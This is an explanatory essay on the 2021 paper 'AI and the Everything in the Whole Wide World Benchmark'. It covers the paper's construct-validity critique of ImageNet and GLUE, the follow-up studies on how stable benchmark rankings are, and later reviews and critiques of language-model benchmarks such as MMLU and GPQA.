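# "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark": can test scores show general progress in AI?

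## The paper and the terms it uses

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) is a position paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) researchers measure progress. Its authors are Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the Mozilla Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley; Emily M. Bender and Amandalynne Paullada of the University of Washington's linguistics department; and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna of Google Research. Denton now publishes as Remi Denton, according to Google Research's *Remi Denton* page.

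AI researchers compare systems mostly by running them on shared tests, and a few of these tests are now treated as measures of whole abilities, such as seeing or understanding language. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that no dataset can measure such a broad ability, because every dataset is finite and contains only what particular people collected in a particular setting. A record score on an image or language test is therefore evidence about performance on that test, and perhaps on similar data, but not about progress towards general vision or general language understanding.

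In TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021), Bender described the motive as a shared frustration with the chase for top scores and "a strong skepticism about the claims of generality". Raji and colleagues presented a first version at a 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They posted the revised paper on 26 November 2021, and it appeared in that year's NeurIPS track on datasets and benchmarks. The workshop abstract lists separate complaints: benchmark builders choose tasks with little regard for the stated goal, the data lose their context, and researchers misread the scores. The 2021 abstract instead frames the problem in terms of a single concept from psychology, construct validity.

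### Grover's museum

The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street children's book, *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*. Grover, a Muppet monster, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for carrots, the Tall Hall, and one for "Things You Find On a Wall". When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

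In the analogy, the museum is a dataset and the rooms are its categories or tasks. Someone chose the rooms, and a different curator would have chosen others. Adding more rooms would not make the museum complete, because the world outside it would still be larger.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" objects less to how little the famous AI tests cover than to how their contents were chosen. A poll of a thousand voters can measure a whole electorate well because the pollster knows which population to sample and draws from it at random. The paper argues that the builders of these tests did nothing comparable for "vision" or "language".

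### Benchmarks, tasks and scores

Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and shares in order to compare methods. A dataset that only its creators use is therefore not a benchmark.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) introduces the subject to philosophers with a small example, MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. The task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, here from an image to a digit. One can specify a task by a description ("say which digit this is") or by a set of examples, here the labelled images. Machine learning researchers tend to rely on the examples, so in practice the task is whatever the dataset contains.

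The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into one score. For MNIST it is accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly. For a system *f* and *n* test images,

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is an image, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its correct label, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The best score so far is the state of the art, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, or some 13 mistakes in every 10,000 images. At that level the benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones, a condition that researchers call saturation.

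The paper uses the phrase "general" benchmark for tests on which people claim that a high score shows a broad ability, such as reading. MNIST is not one of these tests, since nobody claims that a system scoring 99.87% on it can read. The word "general" is often in quotation marks because other people call the tests general and the authors do not believe they are.

### ImageNet and GLUE

The paper's first case is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images in more than 10,000 categories. Its builders took the category names from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, and found the pictures through image search. A system must choose the category of the object in a picture from a fixed list. A related task also requires it to locate objects. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the system's first choice matches the label.

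ImageNet had 20 times the categories and 100 times the images of the popular vision benchmarks before it. From 2012, the top score in its yearly competition was enough to launch a researcher's career. Raji and colleagues quote its creators' description of it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, on the "attempt to map the entire world of objects". Li has called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision.

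The second case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Each is a set of English-language tasks. A system typically receives a sentence or a pair of sentences, sometimes a longer passage, and must pick from a few possible answers. For example, it may have to decide whether a remark about a film is favourable, or whether a second sentence follows from the first. One SuperGLUE task, the CommitmentBank, tests whether a system can tell which claims a speaker is committed to. Someone who says that Kim *knows* the sky is orange is committed to the sky being orange, unlike someone who says that Kim *believes* it. Each task has its own metric, and the overall score is an average across the tasks.

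SuperGLUE's creators wrote that both GLUE and SuperGLUE provide "a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding". The idea is reasonable. A person who knows English can use it for any job that involves English, so one can ask whether a system that learned language on one task can apply it to another. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" grants that such a test measures a specific and possibly well-defined kind of generalization. Its workshop version also reports that GLUE's creators meant it partly as a "playground" where young scholars could try out ideas, and that the field turned it into something grander. So both the builders and the users made inflated claims, in different proportions for the two benchmarks.

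### The Common Task Framework

Researchers began ranking AI systems on shared data as a remedy for exaggeration. In 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers repeatedly failed to keep promises on that scale, and their main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In 1969 John R. Pierce, an engineer and vice-president at Bell Labs, derided speech recognition research as a waste of money. (The 2021 paper misnames him "Wendell Pierce"; the workshop version has the right name.) Pierce charged that researchers had fallen for glamorous theory and neglected actual performance.

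In the 1980s, DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne enlisted the US standards institute, NIST, to create shared speech datasets and judged the programme's success by how well systems recognised the speech in them, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). An early product was TIMIT, a set of speech recordings released as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It already had the now-standard split, with one part for building a system and another for testing it. Fred Jelinek promoted the same approach at IBM, and the company donated Canadian parliamentary records in English and French for work on machine translation.

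This became the Common Task Framework. It has three parts:

- a public training dataset, with the right answer attached to each example;
- a set of enrolled competitors, who all try to produce a rule that predicts those answers;
- a neutral referee, who runs each rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports the score.

The framework made fraud and self-deception harder, and it made research faster. Researchers who used to get experimental results twice a year could now get them every hour. Breakthroughs remained rare, but funders could see the error rate fall.

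All this concerned tasks with a clear practical purpose. For speech transcription, one can check whether the benchmark reflects the job by recording the people who will use the system and comparing its output with what they said. Raji and colleagues complain that researchers later applied the same method to "performance in the abstract", where there is no particular job to check the test against. On their account, a method once used to deflate big claims now supports them, because steadily rising leaderboard scores look like steady progress towards understanding.

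The contrast is not that sharp, because scores on narrow tasks can also be misleading. The workshop version of "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" points out that the standard scores for machine translation are poor at detecting errors with negation, so a system can score well and still turn "do not" into "do". The difference is that a narrow task such as translation has users, who will notice the errors sooner or later and can say what a good translation would have been.

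### Construct validity

The 2021 paper calls the problem one of construct validity, a seventy-year-old term from the testing of people. A construct is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reading ability. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) contrast height, which can be measured with a ruler, with socioeconomic status, which researchers must infer from things like income, education and occupation. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives the example of an IQ test, whose construct validity depends on how far differences in IQ scores correspond to differences in intelligence.

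*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the original account of construct validity, gives a worked example. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) We can use the scores to predict sweaty palms without interpreting what X measures. Saying that X measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and it could be wrong. X might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail.

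More evidence can help decide between the two readings. In the example, X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is. Such agreement between different measures of one construct is called convergent validity. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which one would expect to go with ambition. This lack of correlation with measures of other things is called discriminant validity. Neither finding proves that X measures anxiety, but together they make the rival explanation hard to defend.

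Forty years later, the psychologist Samuel Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, not to the test itself. Suppose an exam in a school subject has questions that demand heavy reading. If the score is supposed to show knowledge of the subject, it will be too low for weak readers. But the same questions may be fair if the score is supposed to predict success in a job that needs both the knowledge and the reading. Likewise, we can't judge whether GLUE is valid until somebody says what a GLUE score is meant to show.

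*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes reliability, which concerns random error (the scatter between repeated measurements), from validity, which concerns systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach's example of height shows how a measurement can be reliable without being valid. When someone measures a person many times with an accurate ruler, the small errors average out. They don't average out when people report their own height on a dating website, because men and women both exaggerate, men by more. A man who always adds five centimetres gives a consistent but wrong answer. Similarly, a benchmark can return nearly the same score on every run while the claim that people draw from it is false.

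External validity is easier to confuse with construct validity, and the 2021 paper does not help when it calls construct validity "an external validity issue". Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a cleaner division. Getting from an ImageNet score to "progress in image classification" takes three inferences:

1. *Generalization* runs from the test pictures to new pictures from the same source. This is ordinary statistics. It is sound if nobody used the test pictures to build the system, if the pictures are independent random draws from one source, and if there are enough of them.
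2. *Extrapolation* runs from ImageNet to other image-classification problems. This is where external validity comes in, the question whether a result on one dataset holds on other data or in other settings.
3. *Conceptualization* runs from ImageNet to image classification as such, and here the issue is construct validity.

A system could pass the second step but fail the third. For example, a digit recognizer might work on cheques and envelopes all over the world, which would be excellent external validity, but that would not be grounds for saying it can read.

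### The scope of the argument

Raji and colleagues limit their claim in three ways. They discuss benchmarks made of datasets and say little about demonstrations of game-playing systems. They do not deny that ImageNet and GLUE are useful, but they object to presenting such benchmarks as measures of general ability. They also set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work. They instead ask whether a score can show generality within a single ability such as vision or language, a question they consider more immediate and "logically prior".

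The 2020 workshop version was less restrained. It called the definition of AGI "almost intentionally vague" and gave an example of someone drawing conclusions far beyond the tasks that benchmarks were designed for. In 2018, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had used performance on ImageNet and GLUE, along with progress on the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, to support the claim that AGI was possible in the short term. The 2021 paper still cites Sutskever, but only for the milder point that people take gains on ImageNet as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI. Using the published paper to dispute a forecast of AGI therefore extends its argument in a direction that the authors took in 2020 and then left out.

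## Why the authors say a dataset cannot measure general ability

The 2021 paper does not set out its argument in numbered steps, but one can reconstruct it as four premises:

1. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the tasks in the test represent that ability.
2. The builders of the "general" benchmarks chose tasks for convenience, not from a theory of the ability.
3. The data come from particular places, languages and times.
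4. Researchers and marketers treat high scores as milestones towards general ability anyway.

Raji and colleagues conclude that existing scores on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE do not establish general ability in vision or language. They also make the stronger claim that no dataset could, because the aim of measuring general-purpose capabilities "cannot be adequately embodied in data-defined benchmarks". They add that enlarging the current tests would not help.

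The weak conclusion depends only on the points about tasks and data, but the authors thought the matter worth a paper because of how people read the scores.

### How the builders chose the tasks

Raji and colleagues report that GLUE's creators informally asked their own colleagues for task ideas, got 30 proposals, and cut the list mainly on practical grounds: "licensing issues, complex formats, and insufficient headroom" (meaning that existing systems already did too well). Of the nine tasks left, two concern single sentences, three concern similarity and paraphrase (the 2021 paper counts only two), and four involve judging whether one text follows from another. To test language understanding as such, GLUE's creators would presumably have started from an account of what understanding involves and then picked tasks to cover it.

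Raji and colleagues object that these tasks leave out pragmatics, the way context lets people mean more than they literally say, and that they do not test negation properly. The complaint about negation is a little unfair to GLUE, because the 2020 workshop version of their paper praises a diagnostic set within GLUE that tests specific constructions linguists have studied well, including negation. So at least one part of the benchmark was based on a theory of language.

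The paper criticizes ImageNet's builders for adopting WordNet's categories almost whole, although WordNet's makers had a different purpose. The original dataset drew on 12 branches of WordNet, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit. Nobody had asked whether these words make a sensible inventory of what there is to see. Later researchers found slurs among the categories for people.

However, "arbitrary" does not quite describe the competition's list of 1,000 categories. Its organisers first drew them at random from more than 5,000, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, which is close to what a pollster does. They removed some obscure categories by hand and later added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. But a random draw from WordNet is representative only of the categories in WordNet, which is not a theory of vision.

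The history of these benchmarks shows that their builders gave no good reason to think they capture the abilities in question, which is enough for the weak conclusion. The benchmarks might still capture those abilities, since a convenience sample can be representative by luck.

### Places, languages and times

Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Shankar and others of where ImageNet's pictures came from. In the 2011 version, 45% came from the United States and over 60% from a small group of Western countries. China and India together supplied only a few per cent, even though ImageNet's creators had translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to widen the search. Another group found that Hindi queries would have produced a very different dataset, with different pictures for "wedding" and "spice".

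The pictures in ImageNet are also dated, because its builders assembled it in the late 2000s. By the time Recht, Roelofs and colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed noticeably.

ImageNet may also favour a particular style of photograph. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt tested ImageNet-trained systems on a similar dataset whose pictures they had selected by caption alone. The systems did much worse than on ImageNet. ImageNet's builders had looked at the pictures when selecting them, which Shirali and Hardt argue favoured simple, stereotypical views of each object.

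As for language, the workshop version suggests that GLUE should have stood for "General Linguistic Understanding of English".

A person with narrow experience can still have a general ability. Someone who speaks one language and has never left one country can still see and understand language. We accept this because we know a lot about people, including how well those who cope in one setting usually cope in others. We can't assume the same of a trained system, because how well it would cope in other settings is what we are trying to find out.

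### How people read the scores

Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, complained in 2012 about how the field summarized its results. Two of its favourite small datasets were about irises and mushrooms. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for sorting irises, she wrote, but someone who intends to eat a mushroom may want at least 99% accuracy on whether it is poisonous. Because the same percentage can mean different things on the two tasks, we learn very little from averaging them. GLUE's headline number is this kind of average, so a system can do badly on one task and still score well overall if it does well on the others.

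A single metric can also mislead. Besides top-1 accuracy, the ImageNet competition used a top-5 score, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the system's five guesses. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, the label is "miniature schnauzer". A system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked correct. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier is marked wrong, although all five would be plausible for a dog sitting in a street.

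Companies have still used the scores in their publicity. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better. We can't tell from these two cases how common the misreading is, but together with the benchmark builders' own statements, they show that some people did hold the view the authors criticize.

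### Could any dataset do it?

The case for the weak conclusion is good, but the strong conclusion is much harder to defend. Raji and colleagues sometimes support it by arguing that no dataset can capture "the full complexity of the details of existence". But a measurement doesn't have to contain the thing it measures. A driving examiner watches someone drive for less than an hour, then licenses them to drive on roads that weren't part of the test. Kane, a theorist of educational testing whom Freiesleben and Zezulka quote, holds that almost every reading of a test score generalizes beyond the items the test-taker answered.

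The statistics are also on the side of small samples. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn items right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 randomly sampled items, a score's 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point. The formula for this margin doesn't include the size of the pool the items are drawn from, so the pool could be infinite. If a finite sample could never support a general measurement, opinion polls and driving tests wouldn't work either.

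The authors make a better argument when they discuss GLUE. Understanding a text takes both linguistic knowledge and world knowledge. Linguistic knowledge is "relatively self-contained" because English has a limited stock of constructions, and they work the same way in a recipe as in a contract. World knowledge is open-ended. To understand "she counted the candles and realized he had lied", a reader has to know about birthday cakes, and no one can list all the facts like this that some text might require. Without a list, there is no pool to draw from at random, so the formula above doesn't apply, and a score of 85% can't be read as a share of any defined whole.

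I think this argument is right about percentages. A score for "language understanding" has no defined meaning until someone says what the items are a sample of. But the argument doesn't fully support the authors' strong conclusion. It doesn't apply to linguistic knowledge, as their praise for the diagnostic set implies. A tester could also define a pool of questions, such as every question people ask a city's librarians in a year, and test a system on a random sample of them. The score would cover a lot, though not everything in the world.

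Researchers can validate a test without drawing a representative sample. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of the anxiety test, the evidence was that scores agreed with other signs of anxiety and not with signs of ambition. Nobody had listed all anxious behaviour and sampled from it. A test can therefore indicate an ability that its items don't represent, so the first premise is too strict. This reduces the strong conclusion to the claim that a dataset cannot show by itself that it measures general ability. The evidence has to come from outside the dataset, and whether any exists is an empirical question.

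Raji and colleagues also argue that text-only tasks cannot thoroughly test common sense or the ability to tell what another speaker has in mind. They may be right, but this objection applies only to datasets limited to text.

### Rankings on new data

The workshop version concedes that benchmarks as large as ImageNet are "quite effective as indicators of performance on other benchmarks". It attributes this to overlap, since a dataset that big is bound to contain the sort of picture that other datasets contain. The matching passage of the 2021 paper omits this concession.

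Recht and colleagues had already built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, pictures from about the same years, and the same instructions to paid labellers. They then tested more than 60 existing systems on it.

Every system did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, fell from 56.5% to 44%. By another measure, the top system's loss equaled about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. The leader dropped to third and the fourth-place system rose to first, with the two practically tied, while AlexNet stayed in 64th.

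The newest systems lost slightly less accuracy on the new test pictures than older systems did, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their systems to the old pictures over the years, the newest systems should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

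This result supports both sides. If a system's score can drop 11 points on a careful copy of a test, then the score does not measure how well the system recognises objects in general. But the comparisons between systems were sound.

A close copy can't show how widely such comparisons hold, so Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible. It matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but it shares none of ImageNet's categories. It has things like cleats and batter instead of dog breeds. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels, so many of them are wrong.

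Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They decided in advance to give all nine the same amount of tuning, so that they couldn't influence the results to match the ranking they expected.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies were far lower, from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the relative gains matched. The best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the relative accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

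The relative quality of the designs carried over from ImageNet. The systems were never trained on it, so they could not have carried over anything learned from it. Overlap between the pictures can hardly explain the result either, since the experiment removed most of that overlap.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow goals, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and writes that "all of this is true." Yet benchmarks drove a decade of progress in computer vision. Hardt explains this by arguing that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through their rankings of models, rather than their scores.

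### Transfer to practical tasks

ImageNot is still a collection of pictures from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked what happens with pictures that someone took for a purpose. They took 19 ImageNet-trained systems, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained them further on six practical tasks. For systems above 70% on ImageNet, they calculated how much each additional ImageNet point was worth on the new task, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

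| Practical task | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, a ten-point improvement on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of half a point or less. The satellite result is uninformative because nearly every system was already close to perfect. Eye disease scores still had room to improve, and changes such as more varied training pictures raised them when better ImageNet designs did not. The winner of the cassava competition found that MobileNet, a small network for phones, did about as well as systems that scored much higher on ImageNet.

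In earlier work, ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on 12 other datasets quite well. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web.

The early jump from AlexNet to its successors helped on practical tasks, and they suspect that most methods that help on ImageNet are useful for some of those tasks, so they don't conclude that ImageNet failed. The link seems to weaken later, among systems that are already good. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found something similar using corrected labels for ImageNet's pictures. Among the weaker half of the systems, each extra point on the original labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the corrected ones, but the relationship was weaker among the stronger systems.

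### What stable rankings show about general ability

A ranking shows which of two systems is better, but not how good either one is. The best design scored 85% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNot but kept the same rank, so its rank doesn't show how close it is to general vision. Claims about milestones depend on how close a system is to the goal, so a ranking alone can't support them.

It is also unclear what ability the rankings measure. ImageNet and ImageNot both ask for one label, from a fixed list, for one picture from the web. The agreement between their rankings is good evidence that some designs are better than others at learning to sort web pictures. Before calling this ability "vision", one would want the rankings to agree with those from quite different tests, and the results for leaves and eyes are not encouraging. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks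 used as measures of a system's capabilities.

The reply is even weaker for language. Hardt writes that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. On popular ones, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. GLUE also combines many tasks, so the ImageNet experiments are not enough to show that its rankings are stable.

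Hardt and the authors therefore disagree less than it seems. Hardt defends benchmarks as a way of choosing between methods, and Raji and colleagues never denied that benchmarks are useful. The dispute is over the strong conclusion, and one of Fang and colleagues' results counts against it. For every practical task except the satellite images, adding a system's average score on the other five tasks improved on a prediction from ImageNet accuracy alone. The more varied set of datasets captured something that ImageNet had missed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that broadening a benchmark does not help.

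## How critics and measurement researchers have used the argument

When a test does not measure what people say it measures, they can drop the claim or build a better test. Since 2021, critics of the AI industry have mostly pressed for dropping the claim, while measurement researchers have worked on better tests. Bender and Hanna, who co-wrote "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", are among the critics, and their co-author Raji is among those trying to improve the tests.

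### Critics of general claims

By late 2023 companies were boasting about their scores on a newer benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google's chief executive said that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0%, making it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) drew on dozens of research papers and datasets behind such tests and on an interview with Bender, who said, "I think the benchmarks lack construct validity." She said that in every case she knew of, the creators had not established that their test measured understanding.

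In the article, Bender applies the 2021 argument directly to newer tests, and the reporters quote the paper. Their findings also fit the paper's complaint about convenience. Students had collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources. HellaSwag tests whether a system can pick the most likely continuation of a described scene. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on it, told the reporters that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up."

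MMLU includes 1,000 questions on "moral scenarios". Each describes two acts and asks which is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. One question pairs a narrator who fakes a stomach ache to leave work early with one who locks the gun safe while their parents sleep, and the correct answer is that only the first act is wrong. Bender objects that a model can answer such questions correctly without having learned good values, and that a high score does not make the model safe to use in decisions.

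Bender also said that systems like Gemini do not know how to reason, because they work by predicting the next stretch of text. That doesn't follow from the 2021 argument. If a test fails to measure reasoning, a high score doesn't show whether the system can reason. Her claim depends on the premise that predicting text cannot involve reasoning, which many people dispute.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go well beyond the 2021 paper, arguing that AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI help executives attract public money and avoid accountability, and help justify limits on regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium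 on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They do not discuss benchmarks or construct validity.

The complaint about definitions overlaps with the 2020 workshop paper, since researchers can't validate a test without defining what it measures. The rest of the essay is about money and motives, and it needs different evidence, because an executive can profit from a true claim.

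Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should drop AGI as a research goal. They cite Raji and colleagues in passing, on the contested meaning of "generality" and on the chase for top scores. Their own argument is about how a field should choose its goals. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to its performance on unseen data, and complain that most papers don't specify which one is meant. They argue that researchers keep chasing top scores because doing so brings reputation and money. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

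These critics think the term "AGI" invites hype however carefully someone defines it, so a better definition would not satisfy them. If the field does want one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. A dataset that validly measured AGI would refute the 2021 paper's claim that no dataset can measure a general ability, but most of these critics' argument would still hold.

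### A review of 445 benchmarks

Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks closely and said little about how common the faults were. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues, including Raji, looked for similar faults across tests for language models. They adapted the 2021 definition of a benchmark to mean a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", meaning whatever the test should measure.

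They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched titles and abstracts for relevant words, and had a language model screen the 2,189 matches, which left 522 papers. Then 29 experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
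|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Random sampling of at least some test items | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that papers offered to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. For their test items, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maths exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

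The reviewers did not always agree with each other. Two of them independently assessed a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with *k* possible answers, on which reviewers agree a share *p* of the time, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that they agreed about 76% of the time. Their disagreement matters most for judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, because it is much easier to see whether a paper reports a statistical test.

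The review also stops at papers from 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses the newest tests and some of the most influential ones. It mostly records what benchmark builders reported, and a builder who reported no evidence of validity may still have built a valid test. The figures support the complaint that researchers seldom check whether their tests are valid, which is a weaker claim than that the tests are invalid.

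In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre survey the wider literature. They also build their definition of a benchmark on the one in the 2021 paper. They collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main purpose is to criticize benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The systemic flaws they identify include poor construct validity, bad incentives and the gaming of results. Because they chose only critical publications, their survey shows which complaints researchers make but not how many benchmarks have these flaws.

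A newer complaint is that AI safety benchmarks allow "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Some researchers have found that scores on these benchmarks rise strongly with general capability, which means the benchmarks lack discriminant validity.

### A reasoning test under two accounts of validity

Measurement researchers disagree about what it would take to validate a test of an ability like reasoning. GPQA, for example, consists of difficult, expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The AI company Anthropic has presented scores on it as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

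Cronbach and Meehl would first ask how reasoning should relate to other abilities, and then check whether the scores fit those predictions. They called the web of predicted relations a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) works out how to build one for language models, using relations from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human mental abilities. On Freiesleben's reading of the theory, reasoning includes narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning should be only weakly related to emotional intelligence.

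The tester then builds a separate benchmark for each narrow task. One item might ask what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer is 21, but this sequence is so famous that a model may simply remember it, so the tester also needs items the model has not seen. Two sequence benchmarks that different people built should give similar results. The reasoning score of a model *f* is a weighted average over the tasks,

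$$R(f) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(f),$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>(f)* is its score on task *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that task. Finally, the tester computes *R* for many models and checks that it rises with their working-memory scores and has no correlation with their emotional-intelligence scores.

On this account, GPQA would not qualify as a reasoning test, because it covers one kind of task and mixes reasoning with knowledge of science. Its scores would count as even partial evidence of reasoning only if they agreed with scores on the other reasoning tasks, and if that agreement were not just the result of well-informed models doing well on everything.

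The predictions may also fail. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning tests and very badly on working memory. Either the tests are poor or a theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. He defends the human theory as a starting point because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they would expect of a person. That justifies checking for the related abilities. But if models keep failing well-made tests of those abilities, it may be better to conclude that a human word like "reason" is misleading when applied to them.

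Messick and Kane begin with what someone wants to conclude from a score or do with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn their approach into four steps: state the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each, and cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, follow a similar procedure with GPQA and consider three claims:

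1. *The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences.* GPQA tests almost exactly this. What remains is to check that its questions cover the subjects fairly and that the result holds outside the test.
2. *The model can answer graduate-level science questions in general.* Someone would also have to show that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams.
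3. *The model can reason in general.* This needs all of the above, and evidence that GPQA agrees with other tests of reasoning and does not just reward knowledge or memorization.

Using a score to make a practical decision adds further conditions. Suppose a firm uses reasoning scores to choose a model that fills in tax forms. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, would ask whether this way of choosing serves the firm's purpose, is fair to different groups, and has harmful wider effects. Bender made a similar point about medical exams. She told The Markup that she would not ask a language model a medical question, but that she might if someone presented its exam score as its credentials. The score could accurately measure exam performance and still be a poor reason to trust the model's medical advice.

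Freiesleben prefers the network because Messick and Kane's approach offers little help in defining reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that claims about constructs need a network, but point out that AI researchers still lack an explicit one. The tax firm doesn't need one because it can test the models on tax forms, but a company that announces progress in "reasoning" does. The 2021 paper was mainly about announcements of that kind.

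### The authors' own alternatives

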